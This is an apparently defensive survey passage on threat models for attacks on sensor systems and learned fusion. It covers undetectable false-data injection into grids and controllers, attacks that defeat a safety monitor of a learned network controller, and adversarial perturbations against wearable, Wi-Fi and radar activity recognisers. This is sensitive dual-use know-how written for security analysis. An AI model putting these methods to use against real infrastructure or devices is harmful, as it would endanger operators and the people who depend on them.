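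The index also depends on what else could explain an odd reading. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) allows for unknown disturbances, which can hide an attack. If the defender makes no assumptions about the size of the disturbances, and there are at least as many disturbances as sensors, an attacker can falsify any one signal without being detected or having to alter another.

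Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 sensors can make at least one invisible injection. In the four-sensor example, this is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 sensors. One of their test grids had 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, for which the formula gives 824 meters, nearly three-quarters of the total. But an attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four, because each unknown affects only the meters in its part of the grid. Their search method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set, so the true minimum could be lower.

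Liu and colleagues also simulated attackers who got their meters at random. With 30% of the meters, an invisible injection was possible about 60% of the time in the large grid, but only about 10% of the time in a smaller grid with 490 meters. Attackers with a specific goal needed more than four well-chosen meters, and up to 27 to put a chosen error into one particular unknown in the large grid. A threat model that gives the attacker 30% of the sensors should therefore specify whether the attacker chose them and which error they want to cause.

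### Using readings over time

The calculation above uses one set of readings at a time, but readings collected over a period can reveal more. For example, two successive position readings can reveal speed. Suppose the state follows x_{k+1} = Ax_k and the sensors read y_k = Cx_k. The system is observable if the readings over some period determine the state. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed.

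Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), established when a defender can recover the state despite s false sensors. Without noise, recovery is possible if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable, in the terminology Shoukry and Tabuada used in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013).

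If an attacker can falsify s sensors, the defender must be able to determine the state after removing any 2s sensors, rather than any s, because the defender doesn't know which sensors are false. Suppose two different states could each explain the same readings if a different set of s sensors were false. The readings from sensors outside both sets fit both states, so the defender can't tell the states apart using those sensors alone. Conversely, if removing some 2s sensors makes two states look the same, an attacker can falsify half of those sensors and leave the defender unable to tell which half is false.

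In the four-sensor example, any two sensors determine the state, but one alone does not. The condition therefore holds for s = 1, where removing 2s sensors leaves two, and fails for s = 2, where it leaves none. With any number of sensors, the condition fails if the attacker controls half or more of them, because removing twice that many leaves none.

These guarantees hold even when the attacker knows the system's equations and noise statistics, has unlimited computing power, and can see the true readings of the sensors under attack, as Mishra and colleagues assume.

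Noise weakens the guarantees, however. Mishra and colleagues consider three sensors that measure the same quantity, one of which gives false readings. Without noise, the other two match exactly, so the defender can trust them. Noise makes even working sensors disagree slightly, so a small false reading may look normal. To deal with this, they search for a pair of sensors whose readings stay consistent with each other over a long period. The resulting estimate can be as accurate as the attack allows, but it is no longer exact.

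A threat model should also specify whether the attacker can switch between sensors. Most of this work assumes that the compromised set stays the same. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that its method can correct for the same maximum number of compromised sensors, just under half, even if the set changes over time. Al-Eryani reports that some systems that withstand attacks on a fixed set fail when the attacker rotates between channels. These findings are compatible because the first gives the maximum for a suitably designed system, and a particular system may fall short of it.

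### Counting devices that share a flaw

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest number of components an attacker must compromise as a rough guide to how likely an attack is, treating attacks that need fewer components as more likely. This makes sense if each component takes separate effort to compromise, but not if several devices run the same software, accept the same password or connect through the same phone. Once an attacker has broken into one of these devices, the others may take almost no extra work.

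The standard advice is to add sensors. Sandberg and Teixeira note that invisible attacks become hard if there are many redundant sensors, each enough to determine the whole state on its own. Ten copies of one product could meet that requirement, yet a single flaw might give an attacker control of all ten.

The defender should therefore group the sensors that the same attack would compromise, and count groups rather than sensors. By the earlier argument, a defender can correct s false groups if the state stays observable after any 2s groups are removed. If sensors 1, 3 and 4 in the example share a flaw, one break-in is enough for an invisible attack. If sensors 1 and 2 are in one device and sensors 3 and 4 are in another, the defender can tell that one device is false but not which one.

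Similar reasoning applies to the three wearable devices, although the recogniser isn't a linear system. If the wrist readings indicate standing and the ankle readings indicate walking, the recogniser has to use the chest readings to decide between them, but the chest device alone is poor at recognising standing. Comparing the devices might therefore reveal that one is false without reliably showing which. If the wrist and ankle devices are the same product, a single flaw could give the attacker 18 of the 23 channels.

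### Learned fusion has no guaranteed number

All these counts depend on equations that link the state to the readings. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends sparse observability to nonlinear systems, but its definition still requires those equations. An engineer can't write equations that turn "walking" into 23 channels of data. Even if the readings contain enough information to expose a false sensor, a trained model may not use it. The model could rely so heavily on one sensor that a false reading there changes the output, a weakness that some attacks on self-driving cars exploit.

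The number of sensors an attacker needs depends on the fusion rule. Suppose 20 sensors each report "yes" or "no". If the fusion centre answers "yes" whenever any sensor does, one false sensor can force that answer. If it follows the majority, one false sensor matters only when the vote is close. Kallas describes an analysis of very large networks in which fusion can remain reliable until half the sensors are false, when the result becomes no better than a coin toss. That limit applies to the best possible fusion, and a model trained on ordinary data may fail with far fewer false sensors.

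Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, simulated an attack on a learned fusion centre. The centre used a support vector machine, a common type of trained classifier, to make a yes-or-no decision from twenty devices' readings. The attacker controlled some of the devices, could read their true measurements and saw the centre's decisions, but didn't know how the centre reached them.

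The attacker first used 2,000 rounds of data to train a neural network to predict the centre's decision from the compromised devices alone. The attacker then compared the network's confidence in its prediction with a threshold to choose which rounds to alter readings in, and sent the true readings in the others. Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the attacker acts when confidence is above or below the threshold, but they say the aim is to exploit rounds in which the evidence is uncertain.

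With eight of the 20 devices under the attacker's control and a threshold of 0.7, the attack succeeded in 83% of the rounds in which the attacker chose to act. The rate was 72% at a threshold of 0.75 and fell sharply above 0.8, so 83% is the rate for a well-tuned attack. If the attacker acted in one round out of ten, for instance, the attack would change about 8% of all the centre's decisions. The success rate also doesn't measure how often a defender would have noticed the attack.

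Eight false sensors out of 20 did a lot of damage here, although a noiseless linear system with enough redundancy could correct nine. In this system, the readings from the uncompromised sensors were noisy, and the classifier was not designed to detect false ones. Luo and colleagues say that the attack has no mathematical guarantee of success, and the results come from simulated data with only two classes. They show that controlling fewer than half the sensors can be enough, but not that eight out of 20 would be enough elsewhere.

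Saying that this attacker controls eight of 20 devices is also incomplete, because the attacker needed to see the centre's decisions during the 2,000 training rounds. At one decision every ten seconds, collecting them would take about five and a half hours. A defender might therefore make this attack harder by keeping the decisions private, without securing any more devices.

### Monitoring a learned controller

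A simpler system that supervises the learned model may still be able to guarantee safety. Al-Eryani analyses a mobile network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell, the area served by one part of the network. A monitor estimates the load from measurements and hands control to a verified backup when the load gets too close to a limit. The controller can be a neural network, but the monitor uses linear equations, so sparse observability applies again.

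Al-Eryani considers a monitor that intervenes only after the load has left a permitted range. Without noise, the monitor keeps the network safe against any q false channels if the system is 2q-sparse observable. If the system isn't, an attacker can defeat the monitor as long as the controller can drive the network into a state that the monitor can't distinguish from a safe one.

The main example has six cells in a ring and eight channels. Six channels come from phones, which an attacker might control, and two come from counters inside the network, which the attacker can't falsify. This system can tolerate one false channel. Al-Eryani found an attack on two channels that exploits a load pattern that appears on only four. The attacker cancels the pattern on two of those four, and the monitor can't determine which pair is false. In a simulation where the monitor chose the wrong explanation,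 it never intervened, and the load reached about 53 times the limit.

A more cautious monitor intervened whenever any plausible explanation was dangerous. It kept the load to 58% of the limit under the same attack. But an attacker can trigger the backup at will, so the attack disrupts the service instead of making it unsafe.

The number of false channels the network can tolerate also depends on what the monitor must estimate. If safety depends only on the total load, the monitor doesn't need to estimate every cell, and the same network can tolerate three false channels instead of one.

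Adding a trusted channel can help even more. With three internal counters instead of two, the trusted channels alone determine the state, so all six phone channels can be false at once. A calculation that treated phones and counters alike would give a limit of two false channels. These figures come from one small, simplified network, so an operator would have to repeat the calculation for their own network.

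The calculation can be misleading if the equations are estimated from data. When Al-Eryani estimated them for the six-cell network, an error of about 0.14% in the estimates raised the apparent limit from one false channel to three, although the network had not changed.

The rearranged four-sensor example shows how this can happen. Two of its sensors measure x_1, and an attacker needs only the other two for an invisible injection. Suppose an engineer estimates that one of the x_1 sensors measures x_1 + 0.001x_2. Under that estimate, the attacker needs three sensors, because the same injection should change that sensor's reading by a thousandth of the shift in x_2. In practice, ordinary noise would hide such a small discrepancy. A tester who reports how many false sensors a system can withstand should therefore also report the smallest discrepancy the defender could detect.

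## Choosing which readings the attacker can see

An attacker who controls one sensor has to choose what that sensor reports, and the best choice often depends on the other sensors' readings. The table compares four views of the system that an attacker might have.

| What the attacker sees | What this reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its own channels, live | What the compromised sensors are measuring now | What the other sensors are measuring |
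| All channels, live | Everything the model has received so far | Readings that don't exist yet |
| Old recordings | How the readings usually behave and fit together | What is happening now |
| The model's outputs | Whether the attack is working | The readings behind each output |

An attacker may have several of these views at once, and the term "black-box" doesn't specify which. For example, the black-box attacker in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) knows nothing about the inside of the model but has access to its inputs and outputs, and can read the whole recorded movement before changing any of it.

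### An attacker who sees only the ankle

Kurniawan and colleagues used recordings of ten people who wore the chest, wrist and ankle devices. Eight supplied the training data for the recogniser, and the other two were the victims. The attacker reads and alters only the nine ankle channels and wants the recogniser to output a chosen activity.

A mask B describes this access, much as the matrix Γ does in the attack space. It is a list of 23 ones and zeros, with a one for each ankle channel. If x_t holds all the readings at time t, the attacker sees

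ẋ_t = B ∘ x_t,

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The server receives

x′_t = x_t + B ∘ G(ẋ_{0:t}),

where G, the generator, is a neural network that turns the ankle readings so far into changes to the ankle channels. The same mask appears in both equations, so this attacker sees exactly what it controls.

To train G, the attacker has to check each attempt on a copy of the recogniser, which needs all 23 channels. The attacker therefore uses a second network, the estimator S, to predict the missing 14 from the ankle readings. Kurniawan and colleagues trained S on complete recordings of other people, alongside a third network trained to distinguish S's estimates from real readings. The attacker then records the victim's ankle readings, fills in the other channels with S, and adjusts G until the copy outputs the chosen activity. During the attack, only G runs, using just the ankle readings.

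Kurniawan and colleagues compared three attackers. One trained G on the victims' real chest and wrist readings, and the other two used estimators trained on data from five people and from three. Averaged over the twelve activities, the estimators' squared error on the victims was 22.3 with five people and 30.1 with three. Training on three people instead of five raised the error from 21.8 to 25.4 for walking and from 20.0 to 35.6 for running.

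With the real readings, every attempt to turn "raising the arms" into "bending the knees" succeeded. Turning "jogging" into "running" was among the hardest, but even for the least successful pair of activities, the attack worked more than half the time. The success rate fell with the five-person estimator and again with the three-person one, although the attack still worked well for some pairs.

Kurniawan and colleagues describe their strongest attacker as having "full knowledge", but it never sees the chest or wrist readings live. It has old recordings of them from the victims themselves. The weaker attackers succeed less often because of two combined disadvantages, since they have to guess the hidden readings and have to learn how to guess them from other people's data. No attacker in the experiment saw all 23 channels live, so the results don't show how much a live view would add.

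The success rates are also based on little data from two victims, with 3,072 ten-second windows each for most activities. Without overlap, that would take eight and a half hours of recording per activity, so the windows must overlap heavily and contain far fewer separate movements. Kurniawan and colleagues don't mention keeping the recordings that trained the generator apart from those that tested it. They also leave the perturbation budget unclear, because they set an ε of 0.3 without explaining what it limits or in what units.

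### Why some attacks survived poor estimates

With the three-person estimator, the attacker could usually turn "raising the arms" into "walking", but mostly failed to turn it into "jogging" or "jumping". The difference can't be due to the estimator, because the victim was raising their arms in every case, so the guesses about the chest and wrist were equally poor for all three target activities.

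Kurniawan and colleagues looked for the cause with integrated gradients, a method that calculates how much each channel contributes to a model's output. In the successful attacks on "walking", the ankle channels contributed most. The attacker knew and controlled those channels exactly, and could make their contribution large enough to decide the result. In other attacks, the unaltered chest and wrist readings contributed substantially. The false ankle readings moved the input to a region where the model treated the unaltered readings as evidence of the target activity. An attacker can plan this only if they know roughly what the unaltered readings are.

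A toy model shows why it matters which readings the attacker can see. Let a be the ankle reading the attacker sends and h a reading hidden from the attacker. Suppose the model outputs "walking" whenever a + h > 1. An attacker who knows only that h is always above −2 can send a = 3 and succeed every time. Now suppose the model outputs "jogging" whenever a × h > 1. The attack can then succeed only if a and h have the same sign. If h is equally likely to be positive or negative, an attacker who cannot see it fails at least half the time, however large a is.

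The attacks on "walking" suggest a strategy for a blind attacker, which is to look for readings that make the other sensors irrelevant. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, studied this strategy in a different setting, where organisations such as a bank and a lender each hold some of the data about a customer and make a joint prediction without showing one another their data. An "adversarial dominating input" is a set of values x_A from one participant for which the output hardly varies, whatever the others contribute:

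Var[f(x_A, x_H)] ≤ ε,

where f is the joint model, the variance is over the other participants' normal inputs x_H, and ε here is a small tolerance rather than a perturbation budget. On models that read handwritten digits, 33.9% of the inputs they designed this way passed a 95% threshold on their measure of dominance.

Pang and colleagues give the attacker in that study a small collection of samples that resemble the other participants' data. The estimator serves a similar purpose in the wearable example. The strategy also requires that a few inputs can determine the model's result. *SecureSense* (2022) reports an attack on Wi-Fi sensing, in which a model recognises people or their movements from the way their bodies disturb radio signals. The attack altered only some of the many radio frequencies that the model used, and it lowered an undefended model's accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.3%.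 The attacker in the wearable example controls a larger share of the inputs, nine of 23 channels, and the single-device tests showed that the ankle device alone could identify most activities.

### How readings made blindly give themselves away

A false reading can fool the model and still contradict the other sensors. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, studied this using what they call a marginal attack. The compromised sensors send readings that follow their usual distribution, for example by looping data from a previous day, but are independent of what the other sensors are measuring now. The attack replaces the joint distribution of compromised and honest readings, p(x_A, x_H), with p(x_A)p(x_H).

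A detector that checks each sensor separately finds nothing wrong, whereas one that compares the sensors can find evidence in every sample. The average amount of evidence is the mutual information between the two groups of sensors, which measures how much the readings of one reveal about the other. For two sensors whose readings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, it equals

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

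The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats per sample, and 0.5 gives 0.14. By Stein's lemma, the best detector with a fixed false-alarm rate misses the attack with a probability of roughly e^(−nI) after n independent samples. The defender needs about 6.9/I samples to reduce the miss rate to one in a thousand, which is 8 samples for a correlation of 0.9 and 48 for 0.5.

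These figures are rough because the formula becomes accurate only over long runs. A defender who also wants very few false alarms will need more samples. The samples must be independent. A wearable takes 50 readings a second, but each is close to the one before, so collecting eight independent samples takes much longer than collecting eight readings.

*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2016) uses a related result that fixes the detection rate instead and gives how fast false alarms can fall. The evidence must then be averaged over readings made under attack rather than normal ones. In the two-sensor example, the average is 3.43 nats per sample for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.5. A tester who converts nats into samples should therefore specify which kind of error the number refers to.

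Kulinski and colleagues argue that a marginal attack is the best an attacker can do to avoid detection without seeing the other sensors. That is too strong if the attacker can see its own sensor live, as they also assume. The sensor's true readings are already correlated with the others, so false readings that follow the true ones keep part of that correlation. If the correlation with the other sensor falls from ρ to r, the evidence per sample is

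(1 − ρr)/(1 − r²) − 1 + ½ ln[(1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²)].

The table applies this to three attackers, all of whom send readings with the right distribution for their own sensor.

| What the attacker sees | What it sends | Samples needed if ρ = 0.9 | Samples needed if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Old recordings of its own sensor | A recording | 8 | 48 |
| Its own sensor, live | Readings with a 0.9 correlation to the true ones | 82 | About 2,800 |
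| Both sensors, live | Readings drawn to fit the other sensor | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Attackers who are harder to catch have less freedom. One who follows the true readings can't stray far from them, and one who matches the other sensor can send only values that are plausible given that sensor's reading. If the two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, those values have a standard deviation 0.44 times the attacked sensor's usual one, compared with 0.87 times for a correlation of 0.5. Such readings may not change the model's output.

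Kulinski and colleagues tested their detector on 25 simulated sensors, one of which the attacker had compromised. They varied the mutual information between that sensor and the rest, and counted a success when the detector raised an alarm and identified the compromised sensor.

| Mutual information (nats) | Equivalent correlation between two sensors | Attacks caught by comparing sensors | Attacks caught by checking each sensor separately |
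|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 96% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 55% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 13% | 0% |

The method performed poorly on real data because relations between sensors also change without an attack. In a set of household energy measurements, the basic version raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. After the researchers adjusted it to allow for natural drift, it detected only 9% of the attacks. When they shuffled the measurements in time, which removed the drift but kept the relations between sensors, it detected 96%. A more flexible statistical model raised detection on the unshuffled data to 63%, but only 55% of its alarms corresponded to actual attacks. With gas sensors in a home, that model detected fewer than 5% of the attacks on unshuffled data.

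A correlation between sensor readings protects the defender only if it is stable. A person's wrist and ankle might move together when the person walks and independently when the person sits, and false readings are harder to detect if the detector has to accept both patterns. An attacker who replays old readings from every sensor at once keeps the correlations intact, which is why replay attacks have worked against industrial detectors.

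### Perturbations prepared in advance

Some attackers need no live readings at all, because they add the same change to every input. This is a universal perturbation. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) defines it as a single δ that satisfies

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P[C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)] ≥ 1 − τ,

where C(x) is the model's output for a random input x, ε is the perturbation budget and τ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. The attacker looks for δ beforehand, using a collection of recorded inputs.

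Some radar systems that recognise movement pad short recordings with extra frames to reach a fixed length. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) describes an attack that puts the prepared pattern only in this padding. The attack can change the prediction without altering any frame in which the person is moving, so the attacker does not need to see the movement.

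Comparing a universal perturbation with one tailored to each input shows how much an attacker loses by not seeing the input. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested both on five kinds of model that recognise activities from Wi-Fi signals, using one dataset from a laboratory and another from ordinary buildings. At the same perturbation budget, tailored attacks succeeded 59% of the time on both datasets. Universal attacks succeeded 45% of the time on the laboratory data and 46% on the other, so attackers who could not see the input kept about three-quarters of their success rate.

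The averages combine attacks that could change the data freely with attacks limited to changes that are physically possible in a radio signal. A real signal can't change abruptly from one moment, frequency or antenna to the next, so the researchers smoothed the perturbations in these attacks. The smoothing made universal perturbations much less effective.

| Universal perturbation | Laboratory data | Data from ordinary buildings |
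|---|---:|---:|
| Any change within the budget | 59.1% | 72.3% |
| Only physically plausible changes | 30.3% | 20.5% |

Results varied widely between models, and the researchers altered the data in software rather than over the air. An attacker inside the receiving device, who can write any numbers, is closer to the top row, while one who must transmit a signal is closer to the bottom row.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tried universal perturbations on models that identify people, and succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the laboratory data and 5.5% on the other dataset. They conclude that identification is much more resistant than activity recognition. But their attacks on identification were targeted and those on activity recognition were not, so at least part of the gap may exist because targeted attacks are harder.

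They describe universal perturbations as a black-box attack, but the formula they use to find one requires a model's gradients. An attacker who doesn't need live readings may therefore still need to know a great deal about the model. A prepared perturbation may also depend on facts about the moment of attack. In a comparison in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026), the "universal" attacker has one fixed pattern for each activity and stretches it to fit the duration. This attacker doesn't need the live signal, but does need to know what the person is doing and how long it will take. The fixed patterns worked well on some models and very poorly on others, including one based on the transformer, a common type of neural network.

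### Dropping the exact model

The ankle attacker had an exact copy of the recogniser. Kurniawan and colleagues note that a stolen copy might contain errors and that the owner might update the original, but they left such cases for future research. *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning*, Kurniawan's 2024 doctoral thesis, repeats the experiment with the same assumption and again leaves inaccurate knowledge of the model to future work. The attacker in Luo and colleagues' simulation had no copy and saw only some of the sensors, but it learned from the centre's decisions and faced a much simpler choice between two answers.

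Kim and colleagues drop the assumption for Wi-Fi sensing. Their attacker is a household router that protects its owner's privacy by spoiling the signals that another device uses to recognise activities. The router has no information about the device's sampling rate, the model it runs, or the start and length of each input window.

The system first trains a surrogate model on recorded signals and calculates perturbations for them. This calculation needs each complete recording, so it can't be done live. The system then trains a second network to imitate those perturbations from only the five most recent measurements, which cover about a tenth of a second. During an attack, this network generates each perturbation as the signal arrives, so the perturbations don't have to line up with the device's window.

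Kim and colleagues tested the system on seven models, with recordings from five environments. It was the only method of its kind in their comparison that reduced every model to the accuracy of random guessing. In its worst case, matching the effect of attacks with direct access to the model's input required a perturbation 1.9 decibels stronger (about a quarter more amplitude). In a live radio test, it cut accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of ordinary data packets still arrived.

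This attacker can observe a great deal, although it is called "zero-knowledge" because the router lacks information about the target device. Radio waves travel between two antennas in the same way in both directions, so the router can measure almost exactly what the device measures, as long as the two exchange packets often enough. The attacker also has labelled recordings of the activities it aims to hide. On the form used earlier, its entries would be "none" for model knowledge and close to "all channels, live" for observation.

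The router attack's success is therefore weak evidence of how the ankle attacker would do without the exact model. The router attack disturbs the whole signal, whereas the ankle attacker must contend with 14 honest channels it can't see. The router attack also succeeds with any wrong output, while the ankle attacker needs a particular one. None of these experiments combines a multi-class recogniser, one compromised device, hidden readings from the others and an unknown model.

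### Seeing the model's outputs

The ankle attacker might recover some of the missing information from the recogniser's outputs. With an exact copy of the model, it could guess the chest and wrist readings and discard any guess that would have produced a different output. Scores for all twelve activities would rule out more guesses than a single label. Kurniawan and colleagues' attacker couldn't see the server's outputs, so their results may understate what an attacker who sees them could do.

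The timing of the outputs also matters, because an output that arrives after a ten-second window has closed can't help the attacker with that window, though it can help with the next one if the wearer keeps doing the same thing. Kim and colleagues considered reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, but it requires a measure of success after each attempt. Their router gets no information about whether the other device has recognised the activity, so they trained it to imitate attacks on the surrogate instead. Because the router has no access to the target model or its outputs, its success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles that model.

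## Choosing what the attacker knows about the model

An attacker who doesn't have the target model must plan the attack using a stand-in, such as a model trained on other data, a rough set of equations or a collection of recordings. The attack then works only to the extent that the stand-in matches the real system. The table lists five levels of knowledge, from an exact model down to recordings alone.

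| What the attacker has | What the attacker computes | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | An attack on the target itself | Only through readings the attacker can't see |
| The target's design, but other training data | An attack on its own trained copy | The copy has learned different parameters |
| A surrogate of another design | An attack on the surrogate | Both the design and the parameters differ |
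| Queries only | How the target's outputs respond to changed inputs | Each answer reveals little, and the inputs tried may differ from the victim's |
| Recordings only | How the readings normally fit together | Noise, and conditions missing from the recordings |

The levels can overlap, since an attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to label training data for a surrogate. Recordings don't show how a classifier makes its decisions, but they may be enough to attack a detector that checks whether readings are consistent with each other.

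### Attacking a surrogate

A model's loss is a number that grows as its output gets further from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the sensor readings raises the loss fastest. An attacker with the exact model can follow the target's gradient, g, but one with only a surrogate has to follow the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, which may point in a different direction.

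Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this costs the attacker. Suppose the changes are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, and the budget limits their Euclidean length to ε. The best change on the surrogate is then εĝ/‖ĝ‖, and its effect on the target is

increase in loss ≈ ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖R,

where R, the alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With the exact model, R = 1. With R = 0.5, the attacker gets half the effect, or needs twice the budget to match it. The length of g depends only on the target, so a model that reacts sharply to small changes is more exposed to attacks from any surrogate.

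The formula also covers an attacker who controls only some channels, if g and ĝ include only the entries for those channels. For the ankle attacker, bad guesses about the chest and wrist readings can make ĝ point in the wrong direction even when the attacker's copy of the model is exact.

Demontis and colleagues identified a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. A complex surrogate may have many small peaks in its loss whose positions depend on the training examples. An attack can climb one of these peaks even though the target's loss has no peak there.

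They tested this on models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for the target and the surrogates. The table shows the error rate for a target that was a neural network trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Without an attack, this target's error rate was 1%.

| Model used to design the attack | Alignment with target | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
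|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The target itself | 1 | 31% | 90% | 100% |
| Same design, other data | 0.65 | 11% | 60% | 100% |
| Same network with regularisation, other data | 0.68 | 13% | 67% | 100% |
| Linear model, strong regularisation, other data | 0.67 | 13% | 68% | 100% |
| Linear model, weak regularisation, other data | 0.28 | 3% | 12% | 71% |

An attacker who knew the target's design but not its parameters did slightly worse than one who used a simple, strongly regularised linear model. Even a model with the same design as the target can be a poor substitute for it, since two weakly regularised linear models trained on separate data had an alignment of only 0.14.

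The attacker also didn't need much data. The strongly regularised linear surrogate still caused a 63% error rate at ε = 2 when trained on only a fifth as many images. But those images came from the same collection as the target's, and an attacker on a sensor system may not have such similar data.

Knowing the parameters mattered a lot at the smaller budgets and hardly at all at the largest. A tester who used only ε = 5 might conclude that keeping the model secret is pointless, while one who used only ε = 1 might conclude that secrecy prevents most attacks. A fair comparison of white-box and surrogate attacks therefore needs several budgets.

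Across all pairs of models, alignment correlated strongly with how much of the white-box error a surrogate attack could achieve (0.91 at ε = 1). In a similar test on Android malware detectors, the correlation was 0.69. A defender can calculate alignment without running any attacks, but it compares surrogates for one target and doesn't measure how vulnerable that target is.

Later work refined these explanations. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derived a lower bound on transfer that rises with both alignment and the surrogate's smoothness. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that image models trained to resist adversarial examples make better surrogates than ordinary ones, because attacks on them target general features that many models share. Attacks on ordinary surrogates could still transfer well between closely related models, such as two sizes of the same network. Knowing the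 target's design may therefore help an attacker more with large image models than it did with the small digit classifiers.

The target's training also affects whether an attack transfers. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier results in which attacks built on ordinary models did not transfer to models trained to resist attack.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) concerns commercial models that take both images and text. It divides a surrogate's gradient into a part that other models share and a part specific to the surrogate. The surrogate-specific part builds up as the attack takes repeated steps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to use several surrogates with different weaknesses, which lowers the risk of relying on one that doesn't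 resemble the target.

### Learning from queries

An attacker with query access can estimate the target's gradient directly instead of using a surrogate's. The simplest way is to change one reading slightly and see how much the model's score changes. Doing this for all 4,500 ankle readings in a ten-second window would take 4,501 queries, including one for the unaltered window. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attack limited to that many would have to use a rougher estimate or search without a gradient.

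The attacker learns less if the system returns only the chosen activity. Most small changes then leave the answer the same, and the attacker gets useful information only near the boundary between two activities.

Each query to the wearable recogniser also needs values for all 23 channels. The stranger described earlier can supply only readings from their own movements or invented ones, and the gradient measured on those readings may be quite different from the gradient for the wearer's current window.

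### An attack built on the wrong equations

For a linear system, a defender can calculate exactly what wrong knowledge costs the attacker. An attacker who knows H can add a = Hc to the readings without changing the residual. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad (2012), in *False Data Injection Attacks with Incomplete Information Against Smart Power Grids*, consider an attacker who believes the matrix is H + Δ, where Δ contains the errors. This attacker adds Hc + Δc. The estimate then shifts by

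c + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWΔc,

and the residual changes by

(I − Γ)Δc, where Γ = H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW.

Both formulas depend on Δc rather than on Δ alone, so an error in the attacker's equations matters only if the chosen attack uses the part that is wrong.

Take the four-sensor system again, with equal weights:

y_1 = x_1, y_2 = x_2, y_3 = x_1 − x_2, y_4 = x_1 + x_2.

The attacker controls sensors 2, 3 and 4 and wants to shift x_2 by c, but believes that sensor 3 measures x_1 − 0.9x_2. The correct injection would be (0, c, −c, c), and the attacker adds (0, c, −0.9c, c). The estimate of x_2 shifts by 0.967c, and the estimate of x_1 shifts by 0.033c, which the attacker did not intend. The residual changes by

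(−0.033c, 0.033c, 0.033c, 0),

which has a length of about 0.058c.

If there is no noise and the alarm sounds when the residual's length exceeds τ, the attacker must keep 0.058c at or below τ, so the largest shift that goes undetected is about 17τ.

| What the attacker believes about sensor 3 | Length of residual | Largest hidden shift in x_2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| It measures x_1 − x_2 (correct) | 0 | No limit |
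| It measures x_1 − 0.99x_2 | 0.0058c | 173τ |
| It measures x_1 − 0.9x_2 | 0.058c | 17τ |
| It measures x_1 − 0.5x_2 | 0.29c | 2.9τ |
| No equations; adds c to sensor 2 only | 0.82c | 0.4τ |

Approximate knowledge still helps the attacker a lot. The attacker with a 10% error can shift x_2 about 40 times as far as one who simply changes sensor 2.

Some errors in H don't expose the attack. If the same attacker controls sensors 1, 3 and 4 and shifts x_1 instead, the correct injection is (c, 0, c, c). The wrong coefficient applies only to x_2, which this attack doesn't change, so the attack is invisible. Overestimating every coefficient by 10% also leaves the attack invisible, because 1.1Hc is the correct injection for a shift of 1.1c. A tester who models partial knowledge by adding random errors to H should therefore let the attacker choose a target that avoids the most doubtful coefficients.

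### Incomplete knowledge of a power grid

In a power grid, the coefficients an attacker is unsure of are often the line admittances, which measure how easily each line carries current. The attacker's values may be out of date because transformer settings change during operation and line properties vary with temperature.

In the linear model, the flow along a line depends on the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. If an attack shifts both angles by the same amount, the flow shouldn't change, whatever the line's admittance. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad use this to prove that an attacker needs to know only the lines on one cut, a set of lines whose removal would split the grid in two. The attacker shifts every angle on one side by one amount and every angle on the other side by another. Only the flows across the cut should change, and the attacker knows those lines exactly. However,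 the attacker can no longer choose an arbitrary error for each part of the grid.

An attacker who doesn't know a complete cut can still choose an attack that is likely to leave only a small trace. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad simulated such an attack on a standard 118-node test grid. The detector raised an alarm in 3.5% of 1,000 trials, compared with 2.5% without an attack. In another 20 scenarios, where the attacker's admittance values were wrong by up to about 20%, the chance of detection was below 10% in all but one.

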